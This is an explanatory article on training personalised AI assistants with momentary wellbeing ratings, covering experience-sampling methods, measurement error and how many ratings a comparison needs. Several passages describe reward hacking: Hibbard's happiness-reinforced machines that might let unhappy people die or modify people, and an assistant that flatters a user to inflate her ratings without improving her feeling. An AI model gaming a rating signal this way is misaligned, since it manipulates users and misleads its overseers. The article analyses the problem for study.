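# Momentary wellbeing ratings as a reward signal for personalised AI assistants

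## How could ratings of momentary wellbeing train an AI assistant?

Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, is a research method in which people report their present state several times a day during their ordinary lives. A typical question is "How happy do you feel right now?", and people usually answer with a number on a scale. This momentary rating describes how they feel when asked, rather than how the past month went or how satisfied they are with life as a whole.

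An AI assistant, a program that converses in ordinary language and helps people with tasks, could learn from momentary wellbeing ratings. Its developers would collect ratings from users, work out which behaviour of the assistant tends to come before high ones, and adjust the assistant to behave that way more often. Current assistants mostly learn from raters who compare candidate responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely, as *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper itself proposes an optional mode aimed at long-term wellbeing. Momentary ratings are appealing because they measure how a person feels rather than which response they prefer, and people can like an answer that does them no good. But they are hard to learn from because sleep, colleagues and the weather also affect them, and may well do so more than a conversation with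 the assistant does.

### How experience sampling works

Researchers collected records of people's momentary feelings before they had devices to prompt them. In one early study, nine adults had to remember to note down their feelings about once an hour for 30 days, according to *SEMA3* (O'Brien, Dozo and colleagues, 2024), which presents a free smartphone app for such surveys. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) dates the current method, in which a signal tells people when to answer, to the early 1970s. In the winter of 1976, a group at the University of Chicago gave 25 adolescents the kind of pagers that doctors carried. The pagers beeped five to seven times a day for a week, at random times between 8 in the morning and 11 at night. At each beep, the adolescents filled in a two-minute form about where they were, what they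 were doing and how they felt, with seven-point scales between opposites such as "happy" and "sad". They answered about 89% of the signals. Programmable watches, pocket computers and finally smartphones replaced the pagers, and the later devices could also record the answers.

A rating request, the signal that asks for a momentary rating, can come at a fixed hour, at a random moment, or after an event that interests the researcher, such as a quarrel or a cigarette. Fixed hours are simple, but people can anticipate the requests and prepare for them. Random moments give a fair sample of the day if people answer most of the requests, but they often miss rare events. Stone and colleagues point out that five requests a day for a week will probably miss every argument a couple has. Event-triggered requests catch the arguments but provide little information about the rest of the day.

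Many studies compromise by dividing the day into blocks and drawing one random moment in each, which covers the whole day and still prevents people from anticipating the prompt. In *Evidence That a Psychopathology Interactome Has Diagnostic Value, Predicting Clinical Needs*, a wristwatch beeped at a random moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 7:30 and 22:30, for six days. The researchers discarded any report that came more than 15 minutes late. A trial with depressed patients, *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect*, used the same blocks and a device that closed the form after ten minutes.

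Asking promptly reduces errors of memory. When people rate how anxious they were over the past month, they can't recall most of the individual moments, so they tend to fall back on general beliefs ("I'm an anxious type"). They can still recall particular episodes from the past day, but they fill the gaps with mental shortcuts. A question about the present moment requires no recall. Stone and colleagues give this as the standard argument for momentary questions. It is a good argument, but it covers only errors of memory, and answers about the present can be wrong for other reasons.

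### Reward, policy and reward model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a number, called the reward. The program's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in a given situation. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, a clinical trial protocol, explains that "learning" here means step-by-step statistical adjustment to data, since readers might otherwise think of patients learning a skill.

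The simplest version is called a bandit, after the slot machine. In each situation, the program picks one of a few actions and receives a reward. It assumes that its choice doesn't affect later situations. Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020) built a bandit from experience-sampling data in *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*. The data came from 114 people with high social anxiety, who received six surveys a day at random times for five weeks. Whenever they had tried to change how they felt, for example by distracting themselves or seeking advice, they rated how well it had worked on a scale from 0 to 10. The program chose among ten such strategies, and its reward was 1 if the rating was above the average of all ratings and 0 otherwise.

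Designers choose how to turn ratings into a reward, and that choice matters. If the average had been 6, ratings of 7 and 10 would have earned the same reward.

Ratings are also scarce. A person will put up with a handful of requests a day, whereas training a large language model (the kind of system behind current assistants) takes a great many examples. Developers can get round this with a reward model, a second model that learns from the available ratings to predict what rating a response would get. Its predictions are then used where no real ratings exist. Ameko and colleagues used a simpler, related method, a regression that predicted the reward from the situation and the strategy. They also note that if the predicting model has the wrong form, its estimates are biased, and the program that learns from them inherits the bias.

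Researchers can use ratings to evaluate an assistant without training it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for example, compares the moods of people who talked with differently built assistants, and the ratings had no influence on how those assistants behaved. If ratings are used only for evaluation, an error in them leads to a wrong conclusion about the assistant but doesn't change it. When the same ratings are used as a reward, the error changes the assistant, which affects its next conversations and the ratings they produce.

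*Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, proposed giving machines positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, producing what is now called a reward model. Engineers would then build the result into much more capable machines as their basic source of reinforcement. Hibbard warned against reducing the goal to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

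Critics saw other ways for such a machine to score highly. One objection, discussed in the essay *Magical Categories*, was that it would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard rejected that objection, but he later conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the machine would do best by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy.

### One user, two styles, one day

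To see the mechanism in a much smaller case, suppose that one user talks with an assistant on her phone throughout the day. The assistant can use a warm style, in which it reassures her and agrees where it can, or a frank style, in which it asks questions and points out problems. Five times a day the phone shows her the question "How do you feel right now?" with a slider from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good).

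The day from 8:00 to 23:00 has five three-hour blocks, with one rating request at a random moment in each. The assistant keeps to one style for a whole block and credits the block's rating to that style. On average, it uses the style with the higher mean rating so far in four out of five blocks and the other style in one. If it never returned to the lower-rated style, a few unlucky early ratings could rule a style out permanently.

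At the start of the day, the warm style has an average rating of 62.0 and the frank style 61.0. Each average comes from 20 ratings collected in an opening phase, when the assistant alternated between the two styles. The day then goes as follows.

| Block | Style | Request | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00–11:00 | warm | 9:40 | 58 |
| 11:00–14:00 | warm | 12:15 | no answer |
| 14:00–17:00 | frank | 15:05 | 78 |
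| 17:00–20:00 | warm | 18:30 | 55 |
| 20:00–23:00 | warm | 21:50 | 64 |

The user is in a meeting when a rating request arrives at 12:15. It expires unanswered after ten minutes, so the assistant learns nothing from that block. At 15:05 she has just heard that her brother's operation went well. She moves the slider to 78, and the assistant attributes the rating to its frank style.

Overnight the program recalculates each style's average rating. The warm style now averages (20 × 62 + 58 + 55 + 64) / 23 = 61.6, and the frank style averages (20 × 61 + 78) / 21 = 61.8. A phone call from a hospital has put the frank style ahead, so from eight the next morning the assistant will be frank in about four blocks out of five.

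More data would correct this particular mistake, because good news is no more likely to arrive in a frank block than in a warm one, but it would take a lot. Suppose the user's ratings typically differ from their average by 15 points, and one style really does raise ratings by 3 points more than the other. The usual standard for planning experiments is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance threshold, which here requires about 390 ratings per style. At five ratings a day, split evenly between the styles, collecting them would take more than five months, even if the user answered every request.

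StayWell, a real programme designed at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to this example. It sent people text messages with advice on coping with low mood and anxiety. *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19* (Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan. Each participant receives one message a day and, three hours later, a request for a mood rating. Every morning an algorithm updates its estimate of which kind of message, at which time of day, goes with better mood. A second group gets messages at random, for comparison.

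Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, report a later trial of the programme with 1,121 adults. Participants were asked "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?", and the algorithm chose whether to send one of six kinds of advice or no message. A third group received only the mood questions. Over 60 days, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24% across the whole sample, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that the algorithm helped people who started with mild or minimal depression, but this finding needs to be tested in a new trial before anyone relies on it.

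The trial used mood ratings as the reward but symptom questionnaires as the main outcome, so its result does not show that mood ratings are useless as a reward. The algorithm may also have had too little data to learn from. It fitted a separate model for each participant, and 60 days give at most 60 ratings across seven options, an average of fewer than nine per option.

### What a rating contains

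In the running example the assistant should raise the user's feeling, but all it ever receives is a number. A simple equation separates the things that go into that number:

rating = a + b × feeling + drift over time + reporting shift + noise

The assistant sees the rating only when the user answers. The terms mean the following.

- The constant a is the number that the user gives when she feels neither good nor bad.
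- The factor b is the number of points by which her rating rises when her feeling improves by one unit.
- The feeling is her actual state at the moment of the request, which nobody else can observe directly.
- Drift over time is a change in her ratings over days or weeks that does not come from her feelings, for instance because she gradually comes to mean something else by "60".
- The reporting shift is a change in the rating that the assistant's behaviour causes without changing the feeling, as when she gives a kindly assistant a kinder number.
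- Noise is the chance variation left over in a single answer, such as a careless thumb on the slider.

Each of these can mislead a learner in a different way, and so can the missing answers. But the 78 at 15:05 may contain no measurement error. The user did feel better, and the mistake was to credit the assistant, which even a perfect instrument would not prevent.

The learner compares two averages, so with a single user the term a is the same under both styles and drops out. It matters again when a system pools several people. Ameko and colleagues set their threshold at the average of all participants, so a person who habitually answers 8 or 9 would generate a reward with almost any strategy. In *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping*, Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi (2024) had a chatbot choose short exercises for 29 parents of young children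 over four weeks. The parents rated their stress before each exercise and again ten minutes after it. Subtracting one rating from the other removes a and any slow drift, but not a reporting shift, since the parents knew what the exercises were for.

A small b shrinks real differences. If the user rates everything between 55 and 60, the benefit of a style that does her good will be hard to distinguish from noise. Drift distorts the comparison when the assistant uses the styles at different times. If her ratings fall over the weeks for any reason, the style that the assistant used more in the early weeks will look better. The opening phase of strict alternation guards against this, but a policy that settles on one style loses much of that protection. Researchers know little about how common such drift is. Stone and colleagues note that the meaning of a question may change with repeated use,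 and that studies have rarely tested for this.

Missing ratings can make a style of reply seem better than it is. If a user ignores rating requests whenever the assistant's frankness has annoyed her, her average rating for frank replies will include only the occasions when it didn't.

Collecting more ratings averages out noise but does not remove a reporting shift. If the frank style improves the user's feeling by the equivalent of 3 points, while the warm style leaves her feeling unchanged but adds 5 points to what she reports, the warm style wins by 2 points. A longer trial then only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. The galaxy of smiling faces is the extreme case of a reporting shift, with maximum expression and no feeling behind it. The error that Hibbard conceded concerns a different term in the equation, the feeling itself. A machine that makes people easier to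 satisfy raises that feeling, and their ratings would correctly reflect the improvement.

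## How accurately does a momentary rating record a feeling?

Drawing on survey research, Stone and colleagues divide answering "How do you feel right now?" into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant information, summing it up and choosing a point on the scale. Asking about the present makes only the retrieval easier. People can still misread the question, sum up their state badly or differ in what they mean by a rating of 60, as in any other survey.

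### Which moment people rate

A momentary rating should at least describe the moment it asks about. In *The Effect of Training on Participant Adherence With a Reporting Time Frame*, Wen, Junghaenel and colleagues (2021) checked this by telephone with fifty people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants received a training call in the morning and four more calls at random times before 5 p.m. Each time, an interviewer asked how happy, anxious, hungry or in pain they had felt "right before the phone call", on a scale from 0 to 100, and then what time they had been thinking of. Half had heard a basic introduction of about two and a half minutes. The others had a seven-minute version in which they practised the questions and got feedback.

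After the basic introduction, 68% of answers described the call itself or the five minutes before it, compared with 98% after the longer training. Stone and colleagues' review reports these figures as shares of participants who focused on the right time, but they are shares of calls. The five-minute window is also generous. Only 23% of answers in the basic group described the time just before the call, compared with 76% in the trained group. In the basic group, 12% of answers went back more than an hour.

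In the example of the warm and frank styles, a rating of how the user felt an hour earlier may be credited to the wrong style. With three-hour blocks, about a third of such ratings would describe the previous block.

People who report how they felt at other times, rather than at the moment of the rating, may be trying to help. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks how angry you are wants to hear about the row you had at lunch, even if you have since calmed down. Small changes in wording also affect which period people report on. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with end-of-day diaries, in which about 35% of people used the intended period when the question began "In the last day" and about 97% did when it began "Today".

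The telephone study relies on people's own accounts of what they were thinking of. This is hard to avoid, but the trained participants may simply have repeated the phrase they had just practised. The study also lasted only one day, so it doesn't show whether people still rate how they feel at that moment after weeks of answering the same question.

### Feelings and judgements about feelings

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has a deeper objection. Since the 1970s he has developed Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which people wear a beeper and note what was in their awareness at the instant before it sounded. Within a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, spending about ten minutes on each beep. They repeat this over several days because people take that long to learn the procedure.

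*Investigating Pristine Inner Experience* (Hurlburt and Heavey, 2015) argues that almost nobody can report a momentary experience without this kind of practice. Asked about the moment of the beep, one participant described reading a series of book summaries and deciding whether each book sounded interesting, which must have taken minutes. Others say things like "I was talking to myself like I always do", which is a belief about themselves. Hurlburt and Heavey tried spoken, written, drawn and filmed instructions, but judging by hundreds of first-day interviews, none worked. They conclude that ordinary experience sampling collects an "ill-defined mixture" of experience, judgements about it and prior assumptions.

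People also use the same word for different feelings. Lapping-Carr and Heavey (2017) point out in *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* that a person who reports feeling sad may mean an empty pit in the stomach, heavy arms and legs, or a mental state with no place in the body. The person may also be thinking about a sad event without feeling anything. A slider rating doesn't distinguish between these.

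The telephone study may not contradict the claim that instructions don't work, because the two groups of researchers set different standards. Wen and colleagues accepted anything within five minutes and took the participants' word for it, whereas Hurlburt wants a single instant and questions people closely about it. Some evidence suggests that plain momentary questions avoid the influence of people's beliefs. Lapping-Carr and Heavey note that men and women describe their emotional lives in line with the stereotype when they look back over a long period, but don't differ significantly in how often they have feelings when they report on single moments.

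Hurlburt and Heavey accept that ordinary experience sampling can be valid and useful, but deny that it is useful because it describes experience faithfully. Ratings can still work as a reward without describing a feeling faithfully, as long as they rise and fall with it. If the user's 62 partly reflects a belief that she is generally fine, her ratings will respond too weakly to real changes (a small b in the equation for a rating). The assistant will then learn the right thing slowly, unless its own behaviour changes the belief. An assistant that keeps telling her how well she is coping could raise her judgement of her state without changing the state, and so learn the wrong thing.

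### What people compare a feeling with

Even someone who attends to the right moment has to decide how good a feeling must be to count as "good". In a laboratory experiment that Stone and colleagues describe, participants felt eleven different pressures applied to the body, in three rounds, and rated the pain of each from 0 to 10. The ratings followed a pressure's rank among those the same person had felt, not its absolute strength, so a given pressure got a higher rating when it was among the strongest in the series. Average ratings did not differ between groups, although some groups had received stronger pressures than others.

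These results fit an account of judgement called range-frequency theory, according to which people place an experience by two comparisons at once:

judgement = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × share of other experiences it exceeds

The position in the range is 0 for the worst experience in mind and 1 for the best, and w is the weight of that comparison. Suppose the user's feelings over the past week ran from 40 to 80 on some hidden scale, and she is now at 60, halfway along the range, so the position is 0.5. After a mostly bad week, 60 may exceed 80% of the moments she has in mind. With equal weights, her judgement is 0.65, and she moves the slider to 65. After a mostly good week, 60 may exceed only 20% of them, and she moves the slider to 35, which is 30 points lower for the same feeling.

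If people rate their moods this way, and an assistant improved every moment of the user's life by the same amount, the ratings would eventually drift back to where they started, because the whole range would move up and each moment would keep its place in it. Such a change in what a number means is called scale recalibration. It distorts a comparison between two styles less, provided that the assistant switches often, because warm and frank blocks then fall in the same week and the user judges both against the same background.

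Nobody knows how strong this effect is outside the laboratory. Stone and colleagues stress that the experiment concerned a bodily sensation over a short session, and that moods over days may behave differently. They mention one hint from daily life, a meta-analysis of experience-sampling studies. In studies that asked people more often, a larger share of the variation was within people rather than between them. One would expect this if people compare their present state with their last answer, but studies that ask more often may also differ in other ways.

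### Reliability within a person and between people

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than error. Between-person reliability concerns differences among people, such as whether someone is generally cheerful or gloomy. Within-person reliability concerns one person's changes over time. Ratings can have the first without the second. If everyone answered every request with their own usual number, the ratings would sort people perfectly, but an assistant would learn nothing from them because no one's ratings would change.

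de Vries and Bartels (2025), in *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing*, give recent values for both. They sent eight short questionnaires a day for a week to 1,086 healthy Dutch adults, all of them twins. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 10 how happy, relaxed, energetic and satisfied they felt, and the researchers averaged the four answers into a score for positive feelings. Four other items, such as "stressed" and "irritated", made up a score for negative feelings. Between-person reliability was 0.83 for positive and 0.80 for negative feelings, and within-person reliability was 0.74 and 0.68. So between a quarter and a third of the ups and downs in a person's score were error.

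These values are based on how well the items in each score agree, so anything that moves all four answers together counts as a real difference. If a user gives more favourable answers on every slider because the assistant is kind, her ratings will look more reliable. High reliability therefore doesn't show that the ratings are valid, because a change in how users report their feelings can pass any reliability test based on agreement among items.

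An assistant that interrupts people several times a day will probably ask only one question each time, so researchers can't estimate the error in the answer by comparing it with answers to similar questions. *New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology*, by Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues, describes two other methods. One repeats the question at the end of the questionnaire and compares the two answers. The other uses a statistical model of how feelings carry over from one assessment to the next, and counts whatever doesn't fit as error. On the same data, error made up 27% of the total variability in people's answers by the first method and 30–50% by the second.

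The true reliability may well lie between the two estimates. People can remember the answer they gave a minute ago and repeat it, which makes a question look more reliable than it is. The model makes it look less reliable, because it treats a real feeling that has passed by the next assessment as error. Tuerlinckx and colleagues report that a single scale from negative to positive is often enough to capture changes in feeling, and that it does better than longer scales on several criteria.

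### Sliders and seven-point scales

The form of the scale could also matter, though studies of one-off surveys disagree about whether people answer differently on a slider than on a scale with a few fixed steps. Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, describe their study as the first experiment on this question in experience sampling. They randomly assigned students at Maastricht University to a seven-point scale or a slider from 0 to 100. The students rated 14 feelings, such as "happy", "lonely" and "stressed", six times a day for two weeks. The analysis covers 63 students who used the seven-point scale and 56 who used the slider.

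Most of the differences were small. Students with the slider gave somewhat higher ratings on average, chose exactly zero less often, and gave answers that were a little more similar to their previous ones. The formats did not differ reliably in how much a person's ratings varied, how many requests went unanswered or how long the answers took. The largest difference was in validity, as students' average ratings matched the questionnaires about psychological symptoms they had filled in before the study much more closely when they had used the slider.

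This is evidence that the slider distinguishes better between people, but it does not show that a slider tracks one person's changes better. For an assistant, the clearer advantage is at the ends of the scale. A user who already gives the lowest possible rating for "lonely" can't report an improvement, and fewer students were at that limit with the slider. The slider in this experiment also showed no marker until the student touched the screen. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that people may keep a preselected answer unless they clearly disagree with it, so a slider that starts at 50 could pull ratings towards the middle.

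The format affects average ratings, so developers who changed it halfway through a comparison would create a difference that the assistant didn't cause.

### One person's scale and everyone's

A company that trained a single assistant on all its users' ratings would have to compare one person's numbers with another's. Researchers have long disagreed about whether that makes sense.

*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that people who choose among ordered answers reveal only an order. A person who moves from 6 to 7 is happier than before, but that step may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8, or as somebody else's step from 6 to 7. The data can't rule out stretching the upper part of the scale, and doing so may make the group with the lower average come out happier. *What does "moderate pain" mean?* (Becker, Fuchs and colleagues, 2020) notes that pain ratings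 in numbers correlate only weakly with ratings in words, which suggests that people attach different sensations to the same number. Comparison standards could have a similar effect on wellbeing ratings. An 80-year-old who compares herself with other 80-year-olds may report better health than one who compares herself with the whole population.

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), however, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's ratings with their later behaviour, using long-running surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later, and the relationship was nearly linear. Such a regular pattern would be hard to explain if everyone used the numbers in their own way.

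The finding is good evidence that the numbers are meaningful, but it does not show that five points from one user equal five points from another. Differences in how people use the scale can average out over thousands of people and still be large between any two of them. The survey also asked about satisfaction with parts of life, not momentary feelings.

An assistant that learns separately for each user can avoid most of this dispute. It only needs each user to keep using the scale in the same way, so that ratings from different weeks can be compared. The same feeling might be a 60 for one user and a 75 for another without affecting what the assistant learns about either.

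A shared assistant can choose the worse style when people use the slider differently. Suppose one user, Ana, moves the slider by 10 points for each unit of feeling, and another, Ben, moves it by 2. Compared with the frank style, the warm style makes Ana feel better by one unit and Ben feel worse by two. Ana's ratings rise by 10 points and Ben's fall by 4, so the average rises by 3 points and a shared assistant will choose the warm style, even though it lowers their combined feeling by one unit. Subtracting each user's own average from the ratings would not help, because it removes the constant a but leaves the factor b.

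Developers could instead divide each user's ratings by how much those ratings usually vary. This gives the right answer if Ana and Ben have equally large ups and downs but report them differently. If Ben is a steadier person, it gives his small changes too much influence. Developers can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

The same user may also interpret a question differently at different times. Stone and colleagues give the example of "I feel too tired to concentrate", which may mean one thing at a desk and another on a sofa. A single question can't reveal such a shift, because the test for it checks whether one item changes differently from the others. If the assistant happened to be frank during working hours and warm in the evening, a change in how the user interpreted the question would look like an effect of style. Choosing the style at random for each block prevents this.

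### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose now that the scale is stable, the user answers about the right moment and there is no reporting shift. The remaining obstacle is noise, in the broad sense of everything that moves her ratings apart from the assistant. The earlier estimate of about 390 ratings per style assumed a typical deviation of 15 points and a true difference of 3. A slightly more pessimistic pair of numbers, 18 points and 2.5 points, more than doubles the requirement. The usual formula is

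ratings per style = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / true difference)²

The standard deviation is the typical distance of her ratings from their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 18 and a difference of 2.5, the formula gives about 813 ratings per style, or 1,626 in all. At four ratings a day, that takes about 406 days.

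A standard deviation of 18 is somewhat high for a typical participant in de Vries and Bartels's study. People's average scores for positive feelings had a standard deviation of 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 53% of all variation lay between people. A typical person's score therefore varied with a standard deviation of about 1, which is 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score averaged four items, which removes some of the noise. If the items are interchangeable, a within-person reliability of 0.74 for the four together implies a standard deviation of about 15 for one item alone. A value of 18 may still be reasonable for a user with stronger mood swings, since the study excluded people whom a doctor had diagnosed with a physical or mental disorder.

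The assumed effect of 2.5 points is also open to question. In the same study, positive feelings averaged 7.18 when people were with others and 6.93 when they were alone, a difference equivalent to 2.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An assistant's style would have to matter almost as much as having company to produce the assumed effect. The next table shows how much depends on these two numbers.

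| Standard deviation | True difference | Ratings per style | Days at four answers a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 2.5 | 304 | 152 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 564 | 282 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 813 | 406 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 5,080 | 2,540 |

With a difference of one point, the comparison would take about seven years.

Better measurement alone would not help much. If 27% of the variance in the user's ratings were error, a perfect instrument would only reduce the number of ratings needed from 813 to about 593.

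One remedy is to ask her for a rating before the conversation as well as after it. Much of what affects the later rating, such as a bad night or good news from a hospital, also affects the earlier one, so a statistical adjustment can remove it. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance, and the number of later ratings needed per style falls from 813 to about 415. Subtracting the earlier rating from the later one instead, as in the trial of stress exercises for parents, would require about 488.

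Each conversation now needs two answers, which reduces the saving. If the user will give at most four answers a day, those cover only two conversations, and collecting 830 pairs takes 415 days, slightly longer than before. The earlier rating saves time only if she is willing to answer more often. A correlation of 0.7 is also optimistic. If 27% of the variation in single answers is error, two ratings of an unchanged feeling would correlate at only about 0.73, and if half of it is error, they would correlate at 0.5. At 0.5, about 610 pairs per style are still needed.

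All these figures also apply only if the assistant uses the two styles equally often. With the four-to-one split in the running example, the number of ratings rises from 1,626 to about 2,540, and the number of days rises from 406 to 635.

Finally, the formula treats the ratings as independent, but moods last. Someone who feels low at noon is more likely than usual to feel low at three, so the later rating partly repeats the earlier one. This matters most when an assistant keeps to one style for a long stretch. If neighbouring ratings correlate at 0.3 and the correlation fades steadily, a long run of ratings carries only about 54% as much information as the same number of independent ones, so each style needs about 1,510 ratings instead of 813. Choosing the style at random again for each block largely avoids this problem, because a low mood that lasts all afternoon then affects both styles.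 It does not help if the effect of a conversation also lasts. If a warm talk in the morning still lifts the user's mood during a frank block in the afternoon, it raises the frank style's ratings, and the measured difference between the styles will be smaller than the real one.

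## Does repeated asking change people's feelings or only their answers?

Comparing two styles may take more than 1,600 ratings from one person, and asking her the same question that often may affect her. She may start to watch her moods, tire of the question or use the slider differently. Psychologists call such effects reactivity, meaning changes in feelings, behaviour or reporting caused by the measurement itself.

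### Three changes that look alike

*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real changes in behaviour, thought or emotion from changes in reporting alone. It also discusses changes in what the question or scale means to the person answering.

Suppose the average rating of the user in the running example rises from 60 to 66 over a month. The questions may have made her notice that she feels worst after late nights, so she now goes to bed earlier and actually feels better. Or she may feel the same as before but have grown tired of admitting to low moods. Or she may still answer as honestly as ever but now mean something different by "good".

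People's understanding of a question can change within minutes. Stone and colleagues' review describes experiments from the 1990s in which people learned from the early questions of an anxiety questionnaire what it was about. On later questions, they applied a stricter standard before calling themselves anxious. If the same thing happens over weeks, reported anxiety will fall even if actual anxiety stays the same.

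Scale recalibration is a change in what people mean by the numbers on a scale, rather than in how they understand the question. Someone who has given birth may redefine the top of a pain scale, and then give a lower number to a pain she would once have rated as severe. Stone and colleagues add that some treatments could also cause recalibration, because they work by changing how people think about their symptoms. An assistant might cause it too if it often tells a user that everybody feels low on Mondays.

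The ratings alone can't show whether people's feelings have changed or only their answers. The equation for a rating adds the feeling and the drift over time, and the assistant receives only the sum. A rise from 60 to 66 could come from a 6-point improvement in feeling, 6 points of upward drift, or a 10-point improvement combined with 4 points of downward drift. Separating them requires other information, such as data from a device that records the same thing or a comparison group with a different history of answering.

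### Experiments on how often and what to ask

If answering questions changes how people feel, answering more of them should change it more. Conner and Reid (2012) tested this by asking people about their happiness at different frequencies over 14 days. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke, 2024) reports that frequent questions made people happier over time if they scored low on depression or on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions. People who scored high became happier when the questions were infrequent. *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method* (Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, 2023) adds that high scorers became less happy when questioned frequently. If this is right, the same schedule of requests could help one user and harm another, and an average over all users would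 hide both effects.

Eisele and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it. They randomly assigned students to three, six or nine rating requests a day for two weeks, with 30 or 60 questions each time, and analysed data from 151 of them. Positive feelings fell from 4.74 to 4.63 on a seven-point scale, with the drop occurring in the first six days. Negative feelings and rumination showed no significant trend. The changes in average feelings did not depend on the number of requests, the length of the questionnaire, or the students' depression and neuroticism scores.

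The fall in positive feelings is equivalent to about 2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Most psychologists would call that small, but it is nearly as large as the 2.5-point effect that the earlier calculations assumed for an assistant's style.

Eisele and colleagues suggest two reasons why they may have missed Conner and Reid's effect. Their sample may have been too small, and their questionnaire covered many subjects, whereas Conner and Reid asked only about happiness. A narrow set of questions may make people pay more attention to what it measures. An assistant that asks only "How do you feel right now?" five times a day would be closer to the Conner and Reid study, so the null result is less reassuring for such an assistant.

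The researchers also interviewed 50 of the students afterwards. Thirty-two said the study had made them more aware of their emotions. One had seen themselves as a pessimist but noticed that their happiness ratings were nearly always above 5 out of 7. Yet the students' momentary ratings of their own emotional awareness had fallen from 3.76 to 3.49. Eisele and colleagues think the first requests may have raised awareness until students got used to them. Alternatively, the students may have remembered a few striking moments and mistaken them for a lasting change. Forty of the 50 said they had kept to their routines, although one had put off swimming so as not to miss a request.

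Ottenstein and colleagues asked 313 students to rate their mood either three or nine times a day for a week. Average mood showed no trend in either group, but emotional clarity rose by 0.05 a day on a seven-point scale. This measured how easy the students found it to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating. The increase did not differ reliably between the groups, so three requests a day may be enough to produce it. However, the clarity questions can't show whether students came to know their feelings better or only got used to the scale.

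The study found that mood stayed level, but the 95% confidence interval for the daily trend runs from −0.01 to 0.03. Over the six days from the first day to the last, that is consistent with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The study therefore rules out large effects of asking on average mood, but not effects as large as the difference between two styles of assistant.

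In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019) varied the content of the questions instead. They randomly divided 90 students into three equal groups. Ten times a day for a week, one group rated positive states such as "cheerful", another rated negative states such as "irritated", and the third rated bodily or neutral states such as "thirsty" and "itchy". None of the three sets of ratings showed a significant trend.

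This is some evidence that asking people about happiness for a week doesn't make them report more of it. It is weaker evidence about their actual mood. The students who rated thirst gave no mood ratings during the week, so nobody knows whether their moods changed differently from those of the students who rated cheerfulness.

All three later experiments studied students for one or two weeks, while training an assistant on one user's ratings could take a year. They suggest that asking has little effect on average mood at first, but they were too short to show whether a small effect grows, levels off or disappears over several months.

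### Comparing reports with a motion sensor

Researchers can check reports of physical activity against a sensor, which they can't do with reports of feelings. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of check to observe drift in reporting directly. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh and reported five times a day how many minutes they had spent sitting or being active. The researchers randomly assigned them to report on either the past two hours or the past five minutes. Sensor-measured activity stayed roughly level during the week, so a change in the gap between report and sensor points to a change in reporting.

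People overstated their activity throughout, and the size of the overstatement changed.

| Period people reported on | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past two hours | 15.2 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Past five minutes | 20.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

The numbers are minutes of overstated activity per hour. The changes were statistically significant in the two-hour group but not in the five-minute group. Toledo and colleagues had expected this, because people have more to reconstruct over a longer period and so more opportunity to change their minds about what counts as activity.

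The result favours questions about the present, but less strongly than the significance tests suggest. Between the first day and the last, the overstatement shrank by 1.5 minutes per hour in the two-hour group and by 1.7 in the five-minute group. The groups differ mainly in the midweek dip. These data are compatible with a small, steady drift in the five-minute reports.

The five-minute reports were also further from the sensor readings. This matters less for an assistant that compares one user's ratings with each other, because a constant error cancels out. An error that changes over time is a bigger problem. Toledo and colleagues give the example of people who start to report their activity more accurately during an exercise programme. Their reported activity falls because they have stopped exaggerating, which can hide a real improvement.

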